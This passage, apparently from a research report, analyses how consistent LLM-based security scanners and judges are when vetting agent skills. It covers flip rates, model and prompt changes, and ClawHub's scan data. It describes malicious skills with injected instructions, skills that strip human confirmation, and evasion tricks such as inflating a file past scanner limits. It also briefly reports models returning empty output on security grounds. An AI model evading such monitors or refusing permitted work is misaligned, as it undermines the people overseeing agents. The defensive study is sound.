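Verdicts on most synthetic datasets vary less partly because scanners are more accurate on them. The attacks follow patterns the makers designed and differ more clearly from the benign skills. If a scanner blocks nearly every attack in every run, its verdicts on those attacks can't vary much. When it blocks a share r of a group of skills in an average run, its three-run non-unanimity rate for that group is at most 3r(1 − r), which it would reach if every skill had the same chance r of being blocked. skill-scanner blocked 97% of the malicious skills in OASB and none of the benign ones, so at most about 5% of the dataset could have received mixed verdicts, and 1.2% did.

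For a less accurate scanner, the same bound helps show whether its misses are random or systematic. SkillSpector blocked about 65% of the attacks in OASB and no benign skills. If it missed the same third of the attacks every time, its verdicts would never change. If it instead had a 65% chance of blocking each attack on each run, about 40% of the dataset would get mixed verdicts over three runs. The measured rate of mixed verdicts was 34.8%, which is close to 40%, so SkillSpector would probably catch many of the attacks it missed if it scanned them again.

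skill-scanner's misses on Skill-Inject follow the opposite pattern. The makers of this dataset inserted malicious instructions into ordinary skills, and skill-scanner missed about 15 of the 100 results. But only three of the dataset's 120 skills changed verdicts, so about a dozen attacks must have passed all three times. Here a low rate of variation goes together with errors that another scan would not correct.

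The differences between scanners are harder to explain. skill-scanner was the most consistent on every dataset. It sends the model a single prompt, so this would make sense if each extra call adds another chance to diverge. However, the amount of text the model processes cannot fully explain the differences. With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter used more tokens per skill than SkillSpector (about 95,000 versus 73,000) but gave mixed verdicts only a third as often.

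Skill-scanner's fixed rules also explain little of its consistency. The rules by themselves block 391 of the 1,477 skills, and the model cannot overturn them in the tested setup, so the verdicts on those skills, about a quarter of the collection, never change. But on OASB, where skill-scanner was steadiest, the rules catch few of the attacks, so most of the consistency there must come from the model.

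The two least consistent scanners, AI-Infra-Guard and SkillSpector, are also the two with a separate review stage, which can drop a finding in one run and keep it in the next. This plausibly explains their greater inconsistency, but Yang and colleagues did not test the scanners with the review switched off.

Two differences in setup also complicate the comparison. Yang and colleagues turned off Qwen3.6's reasoning mode for AI-Infra-Guard, because a single audit otherwise took more than 1,000 seconds, but left it on for the other three scanners. SkillSpector may also have sampled more randomly than necessary. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 issue on SkillSpector's GitHub page, in which the user shi-eric reported that its model-based analyzers run without sampling controls and that its recommendations are therefore not reproducible. If the tested version had this problem, it used the server's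 default temperature, which is typically above zero. In that case, NVIDIA could remove part of the variation by setting the temperature to zero.

The experiment cannot show how large that part is. Random sampling, numerical effects and, for the agent-based scanners, the choice of which files to open could all change a verdict, and Yang and colleagues did not repeat the runs at temperature zero. To limit costs, they also used only Qwen3.6, so the ranking of the scanners might differ with another model.

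A better test would scan the same skills under three conditions: at the default temperature, at temperature zero on an ordinary server, and at temperature zero with batch-invariant kernels. The drop in the flip rate from the first condition to the second would measure the effect of sampling, and the drop from the second to the third the effect of batching. The flip rate in the third condition should be zero if the hardware and software are fixed and the scanner uses saved copies of any outside data. If it were not, the scanner itself would have another source of randomness, such as the order it processes files in or the time limit on a call.

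### Findings that come and go

Verdicts show only the changes that cross a threshold. Snyk (2026), a company that sells code-scanning software, examined the underlying findings. It had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models review ten small JavaScript applications for vulnerabilities. Each configuration reviewed each application five times with the same prompt and code, for 250 reviews in total. Snyk used the 44 findings of its own product, Snyk Code, as the reference, because Snyk Code reports the same problems on every run.

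When a model reported a problem on Snyk's reference list, it usually did so in all five reviews. This was true of 134 of 158 such findings (85%), counted separately for each configuration. Findings outside the list were much less stable.

| Number of reviews, out of five, that contain the finding | Findings outside Snyk's list |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 (15%) |
| 3 | 23 (14%) |
| 4 | 12 (7%) |
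| 5 | 22 (14%) |

Snyk emphasizes that half of these findings appeared only once. A single review will contain a smaller proportion of one-off findings, because recurring findings appear in more reviews. The 161 findings in the table appeared 355 times, and only 80 of those appearances, or 23%, were one-offs. A finding outside the list that appeared in one review had about a 54% chance of appearing in another review of the same application by the same configuration, which is still poor, but better than Snyk's figure implies.

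Snyk's counting method may also explain part of the contrast with the reference findings. Snyk credited a model with a reference finding if the vulnerability type matched, even if the file or line differed. It treated two findings outside the reference list as the same only if type, file and line all matched, so the same problem reported a few lines further down would count as a new finding.

The instability also varied between configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60 findings outside the list, 37 of which appeared only once. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five, all of which appeared more than once. Three of the five configurations accounted for 150 of the 161 findings.

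Some wrong findings appeared in every review. One application contained a function that looks like a database query but only prints the text it receives and returns an empty list. All 25 reviews of this application reported an SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, although there was no database to attack. In another application, all 25 reviews reported an SQL injection that was missing from the reference list, and Snyk thinks the models were probably right. A reviewer who kept only recurring findings would have kept both the false one and the probably correct one.

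Snyk did not turn the findings into verdicts, so its figures do not measure a flip rate. Under a rule like skill-scanner's, a one-off HIGH finding changes the verdict only if the scan contains no other finding of that severity. A malicious tool with one blatant attack may be blocked every time, even if the rest of its report changes from scan to scan. But a single stray HIGH finding is enough to block a benign tool that has no stable findings. Unstable extra findings may therefore harm developers of benign tools more than they harm attackers, although Snyk's results cannot confirm this because its applications are vulnerable rather than malicious.

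### Language-model judges at temperature zero

Experiments with language-model judges remove several possible causes of varying verdicts. The judge reads one or two texts and returns a verdict, usually in one call, without opening files or consulting a live database. If the researcher also sets the temperature to zero and keeps the model version fixed, most of the remaining variation should come from the system that runs the model.

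In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four language-model judges compare ten models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model ten times. All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform at temperature zero, and the platform reported no change in any judge's model version. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, and 5.3% on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Flip rates across all the judges ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, so one judge's rate is a poor guide to another's. When Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated its judgments, none of the ten models switched between beating the baseline overall and losing to it.

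Yorke used a newer version of Arena-Hard and found a far higher rate, with an average of 21.2% of the outcomes differing between two runs. The judge was a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, again at temperature zero. Yorke completed all the runs on one day, so a silent change to the model is an unlikely explanation.

The choice of opponents probably explains much of the gap between these results. Yorke's judge compared GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini, and the overall score was about 53 out of 100, so they were closely matched. In Ayyagari's Arena-Hard test, most of the ten newer models may well have clearly beaten the baseline, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Yorke also allowed three outcomes (win, loss and tie) and averaged two judgments with the answers in opposite orders. A tie in one order and a slight preference in the other counted as a win, so a small shift in either judgment could change the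 outcome. But counting such cases as ties lowered the rate only to 19.3%.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, covers tasks closer to tool scanning, such as deciding whether a model's response is safe or a text is toxic. The researchers gave nine models items likely to make judges uncertain. They repeated each request ten times unchanged and ten times with a random 64-character string added to the system prompt. They also presented opposing arguments in both orders. The models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts, averaged over the three tests. Because this average includes changes to the prompt, it does not measure run-to-run variation alone. The researchers also set the temperature to zero only for models that accept the setting.

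The next table puts these results beside those of the tool scanners, after converting the scanners' figures to flip rates.

| Source | Input | Temperature | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, skill-scanner | 1,477 skills | default | 3% |
| Same test, skill-vetter | 1,477 skills | default | 6% |
| Same test, AI-Infra-Guard | 1,477 skills | default | 17% |
| Same test, SkillSpector | 1,477 skills | default | 18% |
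| Cisco's figure for skill-scanner | skills | 0 | 6–8% |
| Ayyagari, Gemini 2.5 Pro | pairs of answers | 0 | 5% |
| Yorke, GPT-4.1 | closely matched pairs of answers | 0 | 21% |
| *Jagged Judges*, nine models | uncertain items | 0 where possible | 2–9%, average of three tests |

Flip rates of several percent are common at temperature zero, and on difficult inputs a fifth of a registry's verdicts may still change. It is unknown how much setting the temperature to zero would reduce flips, because none of these experiments ran the same system on the same inputs at both zero and nonzero temperatures. The difference between SkillSpector's 18% and a judge's 5% is not a usable estimate, because the models and tasks also differ.

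The judge experiments do not prove that batching causes the remaining changes either. Ayyagari considers numerical effects the likely source but did not isolate them.

In one of Yorke's comparisons, GPT-4.1 changed 18% to 21% of its outcomes when it reasoned before giving a verdict, but only 2% to 7% when the instructions asked for the verdict alone. This fits the explanation that each additional token gives two runs another chance to diverge. But the verdict-only version also dropped other instructions, and the model declared ties in 43.5% of cases instead of 18.5%. A judge that declares a tie whenever it is unsure will look consistent without being any better at the task. A scanner that returned only a verdict might be more consistent for a similar reason, and if it blocked a tool, the tool's developer would get no explanation.

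Missing verdicts can distort all such measurements. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, which extracted the verdict from free text, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers contained no verdict the program could read. Ayyagari later switched to a structured format that requires a verdict field. Yorke's program read all but four of 17,000 answers. A scanner that treats an unreadable answer as a pass or a block adds flips unrelated to the model's assessment of the tool, so a repeated-scan test should count these failures separately.

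### Changes gather on borderline cases

Yorke also tested whether changes are more common near the decision boundary, using one run to measure the margin by which the judge preferred one answer and other runs to count the changes. The margin ranges from 0, a tie, to 2, a strong preference for the same answer regardless of which comes first.

| Margin in a separate run | Outcomes that changed between identical runs |
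|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Outcomes with no margin were about eight times as likely to change as those with the largest margin. Even the latter sometimes changed, so a strongly worded verdict does not guarantee that another run will give the same verdict.

Ayyagari's results show the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly random verdicts on a small group of items and the same verdict in all ten runs on the rest. Its flip rate was about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed and about 5% over all items, so its verdict can have changed on only about one item in eight. If the same variation had been spread evenly, the verdict would have changed on more than a fifth of the items within ten runs.

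However, even a clearly malicious tool can be a borderline case for a scanner. Yang and colleagues confirmed by hand that 95 of the skills in MalWild are malicious, yet AI-Infra-Guard gave mixed verdicts on at least half of them. Whether a tool is borderline depends on how the model interprets it and where the decision rule sets the threshold. An obvious attack can be borderline if the model rates it MEDIUM in some scans and HIGH in others.

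A registry's flip rate therefore depends on how many such tools it receives, which no published test set can show. The registry can estimate the rate by rescanning a random sample of recent submissions. If it scans 400 tools twice and 20 get different verdicts, the flip rate is about 5%, with a margin of error of roughly two points. A sample of only blocked tools or known attacks would not measure this rate, because it would leave out tools that always pass.

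## Experiments that change the model or the instructions

Replacing a scanner's model can change many verdicts at once, often in the same direction. Yang and colleagues ran the four scanners on their 1,477 skills, using Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in turn. The scanners' code stayed the same, but AI-Infra-Guard ran Qwen3.6 with reasoning mode off and the other two models with it on. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate.

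| Scanner | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 95% / 18% | 94% / 18% | 88% / 17% |
| SkillSpector | 69% / 7% | 86% / 10% | 94% / 22% |
| skill-vetter | 93% / 6% | 92% / 7% | 95% / 31% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 88% / 14% | 80% / 7% | 86% / 8% |

No model is best for every scanner. GPT-5.4 gives SkillSpector its highest recall and skill-scanner its lowest.

Several of these swaps mainly trade misses for false alarms. With GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6, skill-vetter blocked 16 more malicious skills but also 145 more benign ones. At its 31% false positive rate with GPT-5.4, skill-vetter would block about 30,000 benign skills in the survey of 98,380 public skills mentioned earlier, compared with about 6,200 with Qwen3.6.

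F1 can make such a trade look like an improvement. SkillSpector's F1 rises from 0.890 with DeepSeek-V4 to 0.902 with GPT-5.4, but 60% of the test skills are malicious, which favors a scanner that blocks more. If malicious and benign skills counted equally, the share of correct verdicts would fall from 87.8% to 86.0%. Replacing Qwen3.6 with DeepSeek-V4 makes AI-Infra-Guard more lenient, lowering its recall by eight points and its false positive rate by six, but its accuracy by the same equal-weight measure barely changes (87.0% to 86.3%).

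A scanner's design limits how much swapping the model can change its verdicts. Skill-scanner's false positive rate stays at 17–18% partly because no model can overturn its fixed rules, which alone block 12% of the benign skills. SkillSpector depends more on the model, because its second pass can discard the rules' findings. Qwen3.6 accounted for most of the cases in which that pass let through an attack the rules had blocked. GPT-5.4 added more false alarms than it removed. For example, it flagged a trading skill for lacking risk warnings and not asking for confirmation before live trades.

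### Losses concentrated in one dataset

Recall dropped most on MalWild, the dataset that contains real attacks and benign skills that look suspicious. The table shows the share of MalWild's 95 malicious skills that each scanner blocked.

| Scanner | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 92% | 93% | 39% |
| SkillSpector | 48% | 78% | 99% |
| skill-vetter | 87% | 91% | 66% |
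| AI-Infra-Guard | 73% | 9% | 47% |

AI-Infra-Guard's F1 on MalWild fell from 0.79 with Qwen3.6 to 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. Yang and colleagues ran each model only once in this comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain. But F1 varied far less across the three repeated runs with Qwen3.6, so run-to-run variation cannot plausibly explain the drop.

Overall averages hide how much detection can fall on a single dataset. AI-Infra-Guard missed 69 more attacks with DeepSeek-V4 than with Qwen3.6, and 60 of those were in MalWild. On OASB, switching from Qwen3.6 to DeepSeek-V4 raised its recall from 94.6% to 96.8%. A registry that tested the new model only on OASB would have approved it and then missed most attacks of the kind in MalWild.

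The same table suggests that GPT-5.4 can recognize these attacks, since SkillSpector blocked 94 of the 95 when using it. Skill-scanner blocked only 37 with the same model, likely because of how it rates severity. In 119 of its 200 misses across the three models, skill-scanner reported the malicious behavior but rated it too low for a block. SkillSpector adds up points across findings, so a few moderate ratings can still result in a block.

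### How a swap compares with a rerun

Two scans with different models would sometimes disagree even if the models were equally strict, because each one's verdicts vary from run to run. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, measures drift as the share of inputs whose outcome differs between consecutive versions. That share includes ordinary run-to-run variation. If the old version blocks a tool with probability p and the new one with probability q, and the scans are independent, they disagree with probability

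p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the average of the two versions' flip rates, and (p − q)² is what the change adds. A rise in the chance of a block from 10% to 90% adds 64 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds only one. A slight shift across many tools is therefore easier to see in the total number of blocks than in the number of changed verdicts.

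In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four models judge, at temperature zero, whether recorded actions of AI agents complied with a safety policy. Two runs of the same model disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of items, depending on the model, while two different models disagreed on 12% to 37%. Subtracting the average disagreement between runs of the same model leaves roughly 8 to 33 percentage points attributable to changing the model. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so a registry's ordinary submissions would probably produce less disagreement.

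The counts that Yang and colleagues give for each dataset imply that replacing Qwen3.6 with GPT-5.4 in skill-vetter changed at least about 55 verdicts on malicious skills and 145 on benign ones, or about 14% of the collection. Two runs with Qwen3.6 disagreed on about 6%.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, report figures that seem to show a much starker contrast. Their scanners read transcripts of AI agents taking tests and rate the evidence of a flaw in the test from 0 to 3. They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa:

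κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of transcripts that one scanner rated i and the other j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, given how often each scanner uses each rating. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A disagreement between ratings of 0 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between 0 and 1.

Kappa can be low even when most verdicts match. Suppose two scanners each block 10 of 100 tools, including 5 that both block. They agree on 90 tools, but would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.44.

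Kappa between runs of GPT-5.4 was 0.740 when it searched for leaked answers in the transcripts used to develop the scanners. Kappa between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.184, but that was for a search for broken tools in a separate test set, so the two figures are not directly comparable. For leaked answers in the development transcripts, Mohl and colleagues say that the two models agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with human graders (0.42 for Sonnet and 0.50 for GPT-5.4). A fairer comparison is therefore 0.74 for a rerun against something between 0.4 and 0.5 for a change of model. This comparison is tentative because they did not test reruns rigorously.

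Some of the disagreement arose because GPT-5.4 misread a whole type of transcript. In simulated customer-service chats, it treated ordinary exchanges of order details as leaked answers, while Sonnet did not. A new model in a tool scanner could likewise misjudge every skill that sends an API key to the service the key is for.

### Rewording the scanner's policy

A registry may also edit the scanner's instructions without meaning to change what they forbid. Weng and colleagues tested such edits by rewriting their safety policy in three ways: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, and moving exceptions to a section at the front. They kept a rewrite only if all three annotators agreed that it preserved the policy's meaning, including its scope, exceptions and threshold. They then measured how often verdicts changed and subtracted the rate of change between identical reruns.

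| Model | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Change between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model that the researchers added as a check, showed no effect from rewording beyond its run-to-run variation. This suggests that more capable models handle rewording better, though one large model is weak evidence. The items whose verdicts changed also differed greatly from model to model, so a registry cannot use one model to identify the items that are fragile for another.

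When Weng and colleagues appended irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and review notes, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. These figures include run-to-run variation, which may account for much of the change in some models. Still, a scanner that writes its own version or the date into every prompt changes its input for no benefit.

Deliberate changes had much larger effects. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe, so the judges do use the policy. However, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from the one they already applied. The two results are compatible if models relax a familiar standard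 more easily than they adopt an unfamiliar one. If a registry bans something most models classify as harmless, the new rule may change few verdicts.

Yang and colleagues added two blocks of instructions to skill-vetter, a tool scanner. One tells the agent not to dismiss an attack just because the skill contains no executable code or the harm comes later. The other tells the agent to find evidence in the files before treating ordinary operations as malicious. The table shows averages over three runs on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills from MalSkillBench that they had not used before.

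| Model | Benign skills blocked, before → after | F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 12.7 → 7.7 | 0.878 → 0.905 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 19.3 → 5.0 | 0.867 → 0.933 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.3 → 8.7 | 0.784 → 0.950 |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest F1 with the old instructions and the highest with the new ones, so its many false alarms in skill-vetter came largely from how it applied that checklist. On another benchmark, SkillSafetyBench, the new instructions raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 0.772 to 0.877 but lowered Qwen3.6's from 0.445 to 0.402. A registry therefore has to compare models again when it changes its prompt, and may need a different prompt when it changes its model.

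### Asking the model a different question

A scanner may also miss something because its prompt doesn't cover it. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied instructions that reduce human control over an agent, such as "Push the tag without confirmation". Most are conveniences rather than attacks, but they remove a check that could stop an agent's mistake or an injected command.

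Sanko and Tian labeled 400 short passages from skills, 61 of which loosened oversight. They ran skill-scanner and SkillSpector on the files with GPT-5.4, then gave the same model their own definitions and the passages to classify.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner with GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Flagged by either scanner | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
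| GPT-5.4 asked about oversight | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Sanko and Tian conclude that the question in the prompts, rather than the model, limits what the scanners find. This is probably mostly right, but the question was not the only difference between the tasks. The scanners had to find suspicious lines in whole files, while GPT-5.4 on its own received passages that the researchers had selected for words related to oversight. That easier task may explain part of the gain. The scanners' prompts ask about malicious behavior, so their low scores here are weak evidence of how well they find attacks.

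About a quarter of SkillSpector's flags were for instructions that increase human control. One of its rules flags "do not auto-approve" as well as instructions to approve automatically. If a registry added a question about oversight to its scanner, the scanner would catch more of the risky instructions, but its verdicts on many unchanged skills could change on the day of the update.

### Successive versions of one model

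Replacing Qwen3.6 with GPT-5.4 is only indirect evidence of what happens when a provider updates a model, because the two models come from different developers. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) provides a closer comparison for security work by testing GPT models on finding vulnerabilities in code. GPT-4o detected 53–56% of the problems in 2024, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 detected about 78% in September 2025. If a scanner's accuracy rose that much on a fixed set of tools, at least 22 of every 100 verdicts would change, so even a clear improvement would cause substantial drift.

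Progress across model versions is not always steady. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tested how securely models write code and found that, for three developers' models, the gap between working code and secure code widened and then narrowed over successive versions. Newer versions are not necessarily more consistent either. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran 26 security prompts ten times each through two versions of a pipeline. The share of runs that gave a prompt's most common verdict was 82% and 86% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 80% and 84% with Sonnet 5. With so few prompts, the two-point difference between the models is negligible.

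The most controlled comparisons of model versions come from other kinds of judging. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals with the same prompt, then checked how much of the top 30% changed.

| Version change | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 39% |
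| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 59% |

The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of this turnover would also occur between two runs of the same version. The new Qwen version was more lenient on average, contrary to a common belief that newer judges are stricter. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores.

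These results distinguish changes that can look the same in an average score. If a new model lowered all of SkillSpector's scores by ten points, lowering the threshold by ten points would restore the old verdicts. If it ranked the skills in a different order, no threshold could restore them. If it gave nearly every skill the same score, the score would no longer separate good skills from bad ones.

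In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested five version changes on student essays and found that strictness shifted in all of them, by as much as 133 points on a scale of 1,000. Essays and research proposals differ greatly from malicious tools, so the sizes of these shifts do not carry over to scanners. But the results do show that a version change of only 0.1 can considerably alter a judge's strictness.

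### How drift reaches a registry that changed nothing

Many providers offer a model under an alias, a general name that they can point to a newer version. When they do, a registry that uses the alias gets a new model without changing its configuration. Sunkavalli notes that several vendors' model names work this way.

A fixed model version is usable only while the provider offers it. During Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4 became a "legacy" model on Amazon's platform, and all 12 test requests to it were refused. Such refusals are easy to detect, but they force the registry to choose another model, possibly at short notice. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers may also retire or update models without announcing it, which can make it impossible to repeat an earlier evaluation.

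It is less clear how often behavior changes under a fixed version name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that, with the August 6, 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the protocol and model name were the same and inferred a silent update. That is possible, but a fault in the software that collects the results could also produce eight exact zeros.

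*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) offers weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the model's output failed one test the next day. The researchers suspected a change in the provider's infrastructure, but ordinary run-to-run variation could explain a single failure just as well. A registry would need repeated scans from before and after the suspected change to tell the two apart.

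In the same experiment, newer models sometimes broke the required output format. Given a prompt with missing data, Claude Haiku 3.5 produced the requested structured output, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty structure and cited security concerns. A scanner that treats an empty list of findings as a clean result would pass a tool that the model had not reviewed.

Finally, the scanner itself may be updated. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested SkillSpector 2.1.5 and skill-scanner 2.0.11, while Sanko and Tian used SkillSpector 2.12.0 and skill-scanner 2.2.1. A registry that installs new releases automatically can receive new rules, prompts and score weights together. If its model alias starts pointing to a different model in the same week, its operators cannot tell from the verdicts alone which change caused the drift.

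## What ClawHub's public scan records show

ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills, publishes scan results for tens of thousands of skills, so outsiders can examine a language model's verdicts in daily use. The records include the scanners' findings, the model's verdict and often the model's name. They contain much less about whether a skill would get the same verdict if scanned again.

### From upload to verdict

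OpenClaw, the project that runs ClawHub, described how it scans skills in a blog post about its work with NVIDIA. Three scanners examine each new version of a skill before ClawHub publishes it. Static rules look for patterns such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords. VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines, checks the bundled files. SkillSpector assesses the instructions and the capabilities that the skill declares. An agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then weighs the three reports along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenClaw calls this last review ClawScan.

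SkillSpector's findings are advisory on ClawHub. A score that would mean DO NOT INSTALL under SkillSpector's own rule does not block anything, and the outcome depends on the agent's judgment, much as it does with skill-vetter.

ClawHub's audit process has kept changing. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawScan's risk analysis as the parts of an audit. The newest version adds AI-Infra-Guard, which supplies evidence to ClawScan but cannot block a skill by itself. AI-Infra-Guard 0.2.1 cannot inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects every skill that contains one until Tencent releases a fix. An unchanged skill with such a file could have passed in the spring and would now fail on upload, regardless of the model's verdict.

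The role of the static rules also seems to have changed. ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, which survives in a copy of the registry's code, says that a static match with a malicious signature blocks a skill immediately. The newest documentation says that static results are internal context for ClawScan and not a reason to block installation. If both accounts were accurate when OpenClaw wrote them, some verdicts that used to be the same on every scan now depend on a model.

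OpenClaw has open-sourced the reviewing program. In the July version of OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the configuration for ClawHub combines SkillSpector and the static rules with GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort. OpenClaw says this matches production, although it omits VirusTotal. Security researchers can propose changes to the configuration, which the maintainers check on a subset of one benchmark, SkillTrustBench. This test is narrow because a change's losses can be concentrated in another dataset, as they were in MalWild.

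### The May 2026 snapshot

On May 31, 2026, Koc and colleagues took a snapshot of the latest public version of each of 67,453 skills and released it as the dataset ClawHub Security Signals. GPT-5.5 had produced 99.6% of the verdicts, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini the rest. For each verdict, the last four columns of the table give the share of skills that a given scanner flagged, or that no scanner flagged.

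| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static rules | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 (61.9%) | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 (37.8%) | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 (0.3%) | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

"Suspicious" is a warning to look at a skill before trusting it, and it covers a lot of legitimate software. One skill with this verdict controls Roku television devices and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawScan flagged it for also accepting commands through Telegram without making this clear or properly controlling who can send them.

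Koc and colleagues acknowledge that a different model or configuration could change which skills are rated clean or suspicious. Their counts suggest that these ratings depend heavily on the model's judgment. ClawScan gave a clean verdict to 41% of the skills that SkillSpector had flagged, and a suspicious or malicious verdict to 17% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample records shown with the dataset include a publishing tool that ClawScan called clean with high confidence, although SkillSpector had given it the maximum score of 100. Another skill, which downloads 3D models, had no flags. ClawScan called it suspicious, also with high confidence, because it unpacks the downloaded files without strong safety checks.

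Neither verdict is obviously wrong, but a second scan could plausibly reverse either one. OpenClaw has not published ClawScan's flip rate, the share of skills whose verdict changes between two scans. In a catalog of this size, each percentage point would represent about 670 skills.

The model also rates its own confidence, as high for 87.1% of the skills, medium for 12.5% and low for 0.4%. The high ratings may be only weak evidence of stability, since even the strongest preferences of Yorke's judge sometimes changed. A low rating can indicate a simple fault in the scan. For one documentation skill, ClawScan returned clean with low confidence and noted that the skill's files were missing from its workspace. A registry that used only the verdict would treat this skill like one the model had examined.

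All of these verdicts are automated, so the snapshot cannot show how often they are right. Koc and colleagues say people had confirmed some of the skills as malicious, but they did not release those labels. The scanners certainly missed some malicious skills. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, found five that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026, including one whose author had inflated a file to exceed the scanners' size limits. The proportions also reflect one registry's submissions and policies. For example, ClawHub may label a skill malicious because it helps users get around CAPTCHAs and bot detection, which another registry might allow.

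### Disagreement between scanners

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills in the snapshot. Of these, 29,153 (81.9%) were flagged by only one scanner and 468 by all three. These figures do not measure run-to-run variation. The three scanners largely look for different things, so they could produce this pattern even if each gave the same verdict every time it scanned the same skill.

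Differences in how often the scanners flag skills also explain much of the low overlap. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static rules 6.6%, which helps explain why 91% of the flags without support from a second scanner are SkillSpector's. Koc and colleagues measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of skills that both scanners flagged divided by the number that at least one flagged. The index is 0.104 for SkillSpector and the static rules. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the static rules did, the index would have been only 4,434 / 32,856, or 0.135.

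SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static rules flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged, both well above the 48.7% it flagged overall. OpenClaw's summary that the scanners "barely overlap at all" fits VirusTotal and the static rules better. Those two flagged similar numbers of skills, so they could have overlapped on most of them, but they had only 586 in common.

The scanners differ most on the 206 malicious skills, of which VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Koc and colleagues say the evidence was probably in bundled code or in a skill's origin, which SkillSpector does not have full access to in ClawHub's setup. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because even if SkillSpector missed the malware, it should still have flagged many of these skills for the same reasons it flags half the catalog. Some of them may have no usable SkillSpector result, as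 is true of 1,247 skills in the snapshot, and Koc and colleagues count missing and failed scans as no flag. For 50 of the malicious skills, no scanner had raised a flag, and ClawScan relied on their origin, metadata and moderation history.

In a later crawl of ClawHub, Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector results for 84,560 skills and AI-Infra-Guard results for 83,473. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it scanned. It reported at least one finding rated HIGH or above for 50.4%, compared with 28.0% for AI-Infra-Guard. Most of the flagged skills are probably harmless, which may be why OpenClaw treats such findings as advisory.

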